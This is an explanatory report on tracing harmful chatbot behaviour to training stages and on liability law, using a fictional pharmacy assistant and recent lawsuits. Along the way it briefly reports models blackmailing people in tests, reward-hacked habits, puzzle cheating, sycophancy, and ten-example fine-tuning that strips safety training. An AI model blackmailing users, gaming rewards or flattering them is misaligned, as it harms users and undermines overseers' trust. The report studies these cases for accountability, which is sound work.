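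The fictional developer could adapt this to four approvals:

| Approval needed before | Evidence | Grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Total computation so far, tests of the starting checkpoint, proof that monitoring covers every run | A run that nobody is monitoring |
| Use by staff | Tests of honesty and obedience to restrictions, replays of real work, all alerts from training | An alert that nobody has explained |
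| Release | Tests by outsiders, alerts from staff use, a published summary of results | A score below the minimum set in advance |
| Restart after a pause | The cause, the repair, and a test by someone who didn't make the repair | An unknown cause |

Companies tend to be vaguest about what would let them restart a paused training run. OpenAI wrote in August that its largest run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much would be enough. A developer under commercial pressure will find it easier to follow a standard it set before the pause than to agree on one while expensive chips sit idle.

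Who makes the decision also matters. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 describes the group's checks on decisions at each stage as possible rather than certain, so an executive who wants to launch could meet little formal resistance. The fictional developer should require a written recommendation every time and send it to the board with the safety case and any reasons for overruling the recommendation.

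Stopping a run should require much less authority than starting one. OpenAI can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but in September most of the delay came between the human check and the decision to stop. The engineer on duty should be able to order a stop without asking a manager, and should face no penalty for a false alarm. They should also record when the alert arrived and when someone first understood it. Lawyers will need both times to work out whether the company has 72 hours, five days or 15 days to file its report.

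## Finding the stage that caused a behaviour

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant has told a patient to take twice the maximum dose on the leaflet. The right fix depends on where that answer came from. The chain can rewrite its instructions to the chatbot in an afternoon, but only the developer can repeat a stage of training, and the cost depends on the stage. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 cost about $226,000 in chip time, while repeating the fictional developer's pretraining would cost $13 million.

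An investigator would therefore try the cheapest explanations first:

1. Reproduce the answer with the same model version, conversation and settings.
2. Change the product's settings one at a time, to see whether the model gives the answer without them.
3. Put the same questions to the checkpoint saved after each training stage.
4. Search the data of the stage where the behaviour appears.
5. Repeat that stage without the suspected data or reward, if the developer can afford it.

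### Checking the product first

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the investigator may need hundreds of attempts to see a rare answer again. The investigator also needs everything the model received, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts before each conversation), any leaflet the assistant looked up, and anything it had stored about the patient. If the assistant correctly copied a misprinted dose from a leaflet, retraining the model would waste money because the error is in the leaflet.

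*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned shared memory was mistaken for a misaligned model. This mistake is easy to make if the log contains only the final answer, and it may lead operators to retrain the model when they should isolate the memory.

Product settings can also explain part of a behaviour while obscuring its other causes. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which had its own system prompt. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin".

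After the system prompt appeared to be the cause, OpenAI staff also compared answers from reinforcement learning. They found that the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, mentions also rose in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. Many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained the words too, and that model used them more than its predecessor did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI, one model's rewarded answers became training data for later models. The company removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so its account can't show how much each contributed.

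### Comparing the checkpoints

If the chain's settings are harmless, the investigator asks three of the developer's checkpoints 500 questions about doses, and pharmacists mark the answers.

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers | Rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| After demonstrations | 15 of 500 | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 110 of 500 | 22% | 18.6% to 25.8% |

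The standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{500}}$$

The standard error for the rise from 2 to 3 percent is 1.0 point, as large as the rise itself, so the demonstrations may have changed nothing. The investigator would need about 3,800 answers per checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference that small. For the rise from 3 to 22 percent, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the true rise is probably between about 15 and 23 points. The investigator should look at reinforcement learning next, beginning with the reward model's scores for named doses. It would also help to test several checkpoints within that run, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did for reward-seeking.

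These ranges assume 500 different questions. If the investigator instead asks 50 questions ten times each, answers to the same question will resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.3, the 500 answers carry only as much information as 135 independent ones. The margin on the 19-point rise then grows from about 4 points to 8, which doesn't change the conclusion here but would make a closer comparison inconclusive.

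The base model's 2 percent is harder to interpret, because a base model often doesn't answer the question. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested a version of Olmo 3 from before its training on demonstrations. It gave a usable answer 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's released model. If the fictional base model were similar, about 73 of its 500 answers would be usable, and the ten harmful answers would be 14 percent of those. That would change the conclusion, because the base model would already have had the tendency, the demonstrations would have suppressed it, and reinforcement learning would have brought it back. Investigators should therefore report harmful answers as a share of usable answers as well as of all answers.

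### Why the jump can mislead

A late stage can bring out something the model learned much earlier. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests: that the alignment training accidentally encouraged it, that the behaviour carried over from other training, or that the alignment training had a gap, where the model behaved as it had learned to in pretraining. They now mostly believe the third. Almost all of the alignment data was ordinary chat without tools, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, even in the unmodified run, which counts against the first two explanations.

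On that account, the model acquired the tendency in pretraining, and a later stage failed to correct it. Comparing checkpoints is a way to find the stage where a behaviour increases, so it would miss this kind of omission. The omission may still have been the easiest thing to fix, since adding tool descriptions to the training chats substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the chats didn't require any tools.

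Two stages can also be necessary together. Suppose the developer corrects its demonstrations, its reward, or both, and repeats the training each time:

| | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Original demonstrations** | 22% harmful | 3% harmful |
| **Corrected demonstrations** | 4% harmful | 2% harmful |

Correcting the reward alone removes 19 points and correcting the demonstrations alone removes 18, which adds up to 37 even though there were only 20 points to remove. There is no good way to divide the harm between the two stages here, because either correction would have prevented nearly all of it. The *Countdown-Code* experiment came close to this pattern, since one model cheated on nearly every puzzle only after both the cheating demonstrations and the reinforcement learning.

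The order of the stages matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions. They compared five training sequences because a single sequence can't separate what a stage does from what it inherits. After training on demonstrations, DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the majority's views least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated them strongly. DPO on a balanced set of opinions also left most of an existing bias in place, so an auditor who found the bias after DPO and checked only the DPO data would find nothing wrong with that data.

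Other work supports this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that when two checkpoints go through identical reinforcement learning, the one that scored higher after training on demonstrations can end up weaker. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Ai2's Tülu 3 models had learned from demonstrations. In later stages, some habits grew stronger, some weakened, and few disappeared. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting how each would change.

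### Searching the training data

The quickest search looks for identical wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an Olmo model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so the program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

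If the dangerous sentence came word for word from an old leaflet, such a tool would find the leaflet, but it would miss a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the matches into short fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool's developers also warn against treating a match as a cause. Plenty of training text has little effect on a model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found political content in roughly 2 to 4 percent of an Olmo model's later training data, but its method detected no corresponding change in the weights.

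Influence functions try to estimate causes directly. They predict how an answer would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. For a document $z$ and an answer $q$, the estimate is proportional to

$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ describes how the loss on the document responds to small changes in the weights, and $\nabla_\theta L(q)$ does the same for the answer. If the two point the same way, training on the document made the answer more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the final weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{21}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

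Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model without those sentences, and picked out the cases that only the first model had learned. For those cases, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences they had removed. The best results were 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", 35 percent for facts, and 30 percent for words such as "himself". An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly.

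Some of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But an investigator who named one document as the cause of a false statement would often be wrong, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame". Their models were also tiny and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. Repeating the reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

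Totals over many documents are more trustworthy than single scores, because the removed sentences scored higher on average in most of the tests. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who added up such estimates to find which kinds of text had shaped a model's social reasoning.

Storage requirements limit the method to the later stages for now. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) handled models with up to 70 billion parameters, but at most 3.8 million training examples, because the stored gradients take up so much space. The fictional developer's 250,000 comparisons are well within that limit, but its 12 billion pretraining documents are about 3,000 times more than the limit. *dattri-LLM* (2026) checked estimates against retraining on models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that keeping more gradient information made the estimates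 more accurate but slower to compute.

### Retraining without the suspects

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has traced a fault from checkpoint to training data. After training on demonstrations, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

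In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's researchers searched the 378,000 preference pairs. They took the answers to 150 such requests from before and after DPO, ran both sets through the earlier checkpoint, and averaged the differences in its internal activity. They then calculated the same difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the average. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

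The researchers then repeated DPO several times with altered data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78 percent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the answers from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84 percent. Once the researchers had built their probe, the search cost about $30 in chip time, a negligible expense for a developer that has its checkpoints and data. A gradient-based method cost $320 and an AI judge cost $500.

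Rosser and Lee had much less success. They chose seven habits that Olmo 3 showed after training on demonstrations, including using bold text, giving liberal-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to rank 25,000 examples, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples had wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10 percent didn't make the model say it any less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits.

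The methods can work. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 ordinary conversations, the AI judge found nearly all of them, and removing the examples it selected cut misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to zero. Rosser and Lee suspect that the persistent habits belonged to an assistant-like character the model had learned before the demonstrations, so almost any chat training would bring out that character. They trained only a small add-on to the model and used 1 percent of the data, so full training might produce different results.

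Refusal was the only habit that filtering reliably removed, which is consistent with Goodfire's result, where the fault was a failure to refuse. If a model gives the wrong number for one drug, the error probably comes from particular examples. A general readiness to name doses may not, so the developer could remove thousands of comparisons without fixing it. The developer should also repeat the stage once with the data unchanged and once with the same number of random examples removed, to see how much of any improvement is due to chance.

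Catching such pairs before training would be better. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports forecasting which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, with the forecasts accounting for about 90 percent of the variation in what the model learned.

### Working without the checkpoints

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that most released models come without intermediate checkpoints, so most investigators outside the developer can't do any of this. With only the final weights, an investigator can still calculate exactly how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer and test for memorised passages. If the developer has also published the base model, comparing the two would show whether the behaviour became common after pretraining, but not in which later stage. The pharmacy chain can likewise compare its fine-tuned version with the model it bought. This is probably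 its most useful test, because a large difference would suggest that its own data caused the behaviour.

An investigator with access only to the model's interface can measure how often the behaviour occurs, vary the system prompt, and compare older versions while they remain available. Outsiders could have used such tests to date GPT-4o's sycophancy to the April 2025 update. But they couldn't have separated the effect of the new feedback signal from those of the other changes, because OpenAI released them together. Saving the tests with dates and version names is important because the developer may withdraw the model before anyone else can repeat them.

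*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an analysis of 151 outside audits of algorithms that found about 8 to 10 percent of recommendations were potentially harmful. So outsiders can measure harm quite well, but Hilbert lists proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four gaps in existing law.

### The records and who holds them

Every step of the procedure depends on something that somebody kept.

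| Record | What an investigator can do with it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident: full conversation, system prompt, documents looked up, model version | Reproduce the answer and rule out the settings | Deployer, and the developer if it runs the model |
| Data versions: a fingerprinted copy of each dataset, with its filters and training order | Search the text and repeat a stage | Developer; vendors may have the originals |
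| Annotator instructions, with the version used for each comparison | Tell a careless annotator from a bad rule | Vendor and developer |
| Reward versions, with their components and weightings | Rescore old answers and change one part at a time | Developer |
| Checkpoints after each stage, and several from reinforcement learning | Find where the rate jumps | Developer, except for a few open models |
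| Training code, settings and random seeds | Make a fair comparison when repeating a stage | Developer |
| Approvals, with test results and objections | Find out who knew of the behaviour and let it through | Developer's managers and board |
| A customer's fine-tuning data and changed weights | Separate the customer's changes from the developer's | Customer, often on the developer's servers |

Seven checkpoints of the fictional model would take up only about one terabyte.

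The developer holds nearly everything in the table, and the patient holds almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe the same imbalance across the industry. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because this information is missing and partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. They also warn that companies have less reason to invest in safety when nobody can trace a harm to them.

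Disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often can't explain how an input led to a particular output, even when they can inspect the model. Hilbert is more optimistic and argues that courts can trace the human decisions from the choice of training objective to the deployed product. The records in the table would usually show who made each decision. But experiments like Goodfire's are needed to show that one of those decisions produced the patient's answer, and even those experiments will fail for some behaviours.

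A court may later order the developer to disclose its records, but it can't restore a deleted checkpoint. When the pharmacy chain buys the model, its contract could require the developer to keep the checkpoints, data and reward versions for as long as patients can sue and, after a serious incident, to run an agreed set of questions on every checkpoint. The chain would get the results without seeing the developer's secrets.

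## Assigning liability for injury after release

Suppose the patient follows the pharmacy assistant's advice, takes twice the maximum dose for a week and suffers lasting liver damage. Even if the patient can trace the advice to a training stage, they must still prove a legal claim to hold anyone liable. Each possible claim depends on different facts about the same training run.

### What the patient has to prove

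A negligence claim is about how a company behaved. In most American states, the patient must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused real harm. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for breach in 1947. If a precaution costs $B$ and reduces the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta P$, a company is careless to skip it when

$$B<\Delta P\times L$$

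Suppose pharmacists would have charged $50,000 to check the developer's 5,000 comparisons about medicines, and their check would have cut the chance of a $2 million injury from 5 percent to 1 percent. The check would have reduced the expected loss by $80,000, more than its price, so skipping it looks careless. Nobody will know these probabilities so exactly, but a jury could find a memo in which managers rejected a cheap safeguard just as persuasive.

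A design defect claim is about the product, and in many states the patient need not prove that the company was careless. California has two tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Under the other, if the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

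To prove failure to warn, the patient must show that the company knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the injury. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough if one in five answers in the developer's own tests contained a harmful dose.

| Element | What the patient needs to show | Training decisions to examine |
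|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company could foresee questions about doses | Choice of prompts, sales to pharmacies |
| Breach | It skipped a reasonable precaution | Audits of the rankings, objections overruled before release |
| Design defect | A safer design was feasible | Reward weighting, refusal rules, earlier checkpoints |
| Failure to warn | It knew or could have known of the danger | Test results by subject, documentation for deployers |
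| Causation | A different decision would have prevented the harm | Checkpoint comparisons, repeated training stages |

Checkpoint tests can help with causation. In the earlier example, correcting the reward cut harmful answers to questions about doses from 22 percent to 3. If those questions resemble the patient's, the probability that the corrected reward would have prevented this harmful answer is at least

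$$\frac{0.22-0.03}{0.22}\approx0.86$$

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 86 percent is strong evidence. If the correction had lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 percent, the same calculation would give 32 percent, and the patient would need other evidence. In either case, the patient still has to show that a safe answer would have led to a safe dose, which the calculation does not cover.

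Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The largest test of these claims concerns ChatGPT and mental health. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Other families and users also sued. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431 (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026).

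Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and motions across the cases, but it is not a ruling on who is right. OpenAI supported it, while Adam's parents and the bank acting for another victim's estate opposed it. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs described eight cases in the petition, all involving GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. Five concerned deaths, including those of two minors. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company witnesses and collect terabytes of records, which could include reward and testing records that outsiders don't normally see.

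All eight cases include claims for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. In four, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That seems harder to prove, since the plaintiffs would have to show that the company deliberately encouraged suicide, not just that its model produced harmful text.

### The training decisions under attack

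The plaintiffs' broadest allegation is that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people talking. They point to flattery, imitation of human empathy, memory of personal details, and invitations to continue the conversation. To link these features to training, the plaintiffs need to know what behavior OpenAI rewarded. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic April 2025 update two weeks after Adam died, so his parents will have to rely mainly on decisions the company made before that update.

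In Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents focus on two changes to OpenAI's written rules. They allege that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing the model to refuse conversations about self-harm and instead told it to stay in the conversation and make the user feel heard. They also allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

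A written rule doesn't affect a model until staff put it into annotators' guidelines, a reward rubric, demonstrations or a system prompt. Adam's parents therefore need records of how OpenAI applied each version of the rule. The growth in his use is limited evidence of the change's effect, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under either rule. Giving the same conversations to checkpoints trained before and after the change would be more informative. OpenAI can also point out that the May 2024 instructions still forbade encouraging self-harm, though Adam's parents argue that those instructions were contradictory.

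The plaintiffs also criticize the testing before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025 at age 24, alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. If true, this would be good evidence of carelessness, but she must also show what longer testing would have found and how OpenAI would have acted on it.

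The allegation fits awkwardly with the rest of her case. She alleges that ChatGPT responded appropriately to her daughter throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o's launch, and that later updates made it dangerous. If so, the testing of the updates matters more than the testing of the original model. Her account could help her design-defect claim, because the earlier version is evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could answer that the later version was better in other ways, or that her daughter's conversations had changed as well as the model.

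McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar allegation by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for their son's mental illness and suicide. Nobody has yet proved any of these allegations at trial.

### Causation, misuse and the meaning of "product"

OpenAI answered Adam's parents in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

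The earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove but don't rule it out, because a product can worsen an existing danger. The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI had a working safeguard, but also that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and let the conversation continue. Courts have often treated suicide as a separate cause that ends a defendant's liability, with exceptions when the defendant's conduct deprived the person of control. The order and content of the messages will therefore matter more than the number of referrals.

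OpenAI also raised misuse as a defence, noting that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. Misuse is generally a good defence only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI could probably have foreseen that a teenager would confide in a chatbot that millions of teenagers use, whatever its terms permitted.

Another dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software-based service". The distinction matters because strict liability covers products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, reasoning that it concerned specific design features. She was also not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's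 output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a US law that protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. The law seems a poor fit for text generated by a company's own model. National Law Review also points out that a plaintiff may struggle to identify the defective part of a model, because nobody programmed its individual sentences. The families can avoid some of this difficulty by challenging decisions that people did make, such as how to weight the reward or when to end testing.

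### The federal case, and where things stood in December 2026

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate brought one of the coordinated cases in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case, but he refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

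The ruling was procedural, but Seeborg's reasons bear on how precisely a claimant must describe a risk. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that what caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with what caused her son's. He also pointed out that failure to warn depends on what the company knew about the particular risk. A test report showing that a model encouraged self-harm might therefore help the son's estate more than the mother's. Similarly, tests on doses would help the pharmacy patient more than a general finding that the chatbot was unreliable.

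On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. More cases are coming, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Bernard and Hendrix report that his lawyers expect the suits they filed on 14 October to join the coordinated proceeding.

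### The suits by eight states

On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight used the same outside lawyers, and many passages in their complaints are identical. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Bernard and Hendrix find many of the same arguments in both disputes.

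The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it knew otherwise. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and bad tax advice. They cite the product's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

Part of the states' task is easier than the families' because a state can often win under consumer protection law by proving that a company made a misleading statement to consumers, without proving that the statement or the chatbot caused a particular death. As in California's suit over OpenAI's testing, the best evidence would be internal test results that don't match the company's public statements. A change in the reward matters less in these cases unless OpenAI misrepresented it.

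Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. This restriction goes far beyond the injuries in the complaints, and a judge would need a test for "aligned" that researchers don't have. OpenAI replied that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Those measures may reduce future harm, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

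### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, so European claimants will have fewer disputes over whether a chatbot is one. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A substantial update after that date may bring an older model under the new rules too. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

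The patient would have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and the product's ability to learn after release.

Both the developer and the pharmacy chain could be liable as manufacturers. The chain sells the assistant under its own name, and the developer supplies the model inside it, which the directive treats as a component. If both are liable, the patient can collect full compensation from either. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the patient.

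The rules on evidence matter most for a model whose developer holds nearly all the records. Once the patient shows a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If there is a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

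Another presumption applies to technically complex cases. If proving a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer that deleted its checkpoints might argue that it has nothing to disclose, but the deletion would also help the patient argue that full proof is excessively difficult.

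A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A chatbot developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch and became dangerous after the developer trained it further with reinforcement learning.

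The directive doesn't create claims between private parties until a member state adopts it into national law, which states must do by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. If a patient's state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it. The patient's lawyers would need to check the national statute and its starting date before relying on a presumption. The older law would still apply to a chatbot that has stayed unchanged since before the deadline.

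### The one-third rule for modified models

The pharmacy chain's own training raises a separate question under the AI Act. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines generally draw the line at one third of the computation used to train the original. For the fictional developer's model, that is

$$\frac{6.3\times10^{24}}{3}=2.1\times10^{24}$$

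operations, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Suppose the chain fine-tunes the model on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual rule, that takes $2.1\times10^{19}$ operations, so the chain is a hundred thousand times below the line. A modifier that did cross it would have to document only its own changes.

One objection to the rule is that a tiny amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. For the fictional model, one pass through ten examples of 500 tokens each would take a billionth of the computation at which the rule applies.

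The one-third rule has advantages. A company can calculate before training whether the rule applies, and thousands of small businesses avoid paperwork meant for AI laboratories. The rule also makes sense for duties like describing training data, since a company that used 50,000 conversations has little to describe. But it is a poor guide to danger, and nobody should read it as a limit on liability.

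The Product Liability Directive has its own test for substantial modification, which applies where product safety rules don't set a threshold. A modification is substantial if it both changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard. Whoever makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product counts as its manufacturer. Fine-tuning that stopped the assistant from asking about other medicines could meet this test however little computation it used. The chain might argue that the one-third rule is itself a safety threshold, but that argument looks weak because the Commission wrote the rule to decide who has duties under the AI Act.

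### Who can blame whom

Five parties contributed in some way to the pharmacy assistant's answer or the patient's response to it.

| Party | Most likely claim | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Developer sues for labels that broke the contract | It followed the developer's guidelines, and the developer accepted the data |
| Developer | Patient sues over design, warnings or testing | The fault came from a later change it couldn't foresee |
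| Company that fine-tunes | Patient sues it as maker of the changed model | The original model already had the fault |
| Deployer | Patient sues over how it tested and supervised the assistant | It reasonably relied on the developer's tests |
| User | A court reduces the user's damages | The mistake was one that the companies should have expected |

The patient is least likely to sue the vendor, because the vendor never dealt with the patient and the developer decided how to use the vendor's rankings. It is also unclear whether a dataset counts as a component under the EU directive, which doesn't treat information as a product. The developer could still sue the vendor under their contract if, for example, annotators had ranked answers without reading them.

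Investors and business partners may also be sued. Suzanne Adams's estate sued Microsoft along with OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). An investment alone doesn't normally make a company liable, so the estate will need evidence that Microsoft took part in decisions about the product.

Sometimes the user harms someone else. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Knowledge is harder to deny in seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the families allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The alleged failure was in OpenAI's monitoring after release, so better pretraining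 or rankings wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

### One injury on three sets of facts

Suppose the patient with liver damage has losses of $2 million, made up of $1.2 million for medical care and lost earnings and $800,000 for pain and suffering.

The fault lay in the developer's reward, which favoured answers that named a dose. The developer's tests by subject had shown the problem, and the chain used the model unchanged. The patient has a good claim for defective design against the developer in California and in Europe. The chain is in a weaker position than it might expect, because it gave patients the assistant and could have tested it with a few hundred questions.

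In California, the chain would probably argue that it provided a service, as courts there have held for pharmacies that dispense prescription drugs. If a jury found it 30 percent at fault for negligence, it would owe up to $1.44 million: the full $1.2 million economic loss, which the patient can collect from any liable defendant, plus 30 percent of the $800,000 noneconomic loss. If the court instead treated both companies as sellers of one defective product, the patient could collect the full $2 million from either. The chain could then claim $1.4 million from the developer. If their contract capped the developer's liability at $300,000, the chain would bear $1.7 million itself.

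The fine-tuning was at fault. The original model gave harmful answers to 2 percent of the questions, and the chain's fine-tuned version gave them to 22 percent. The chain had trained it on conversations in which pharmacists could name doses confidently because they had already checked the customers' records. The developer had warned its customers to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, but the chain hadn't.

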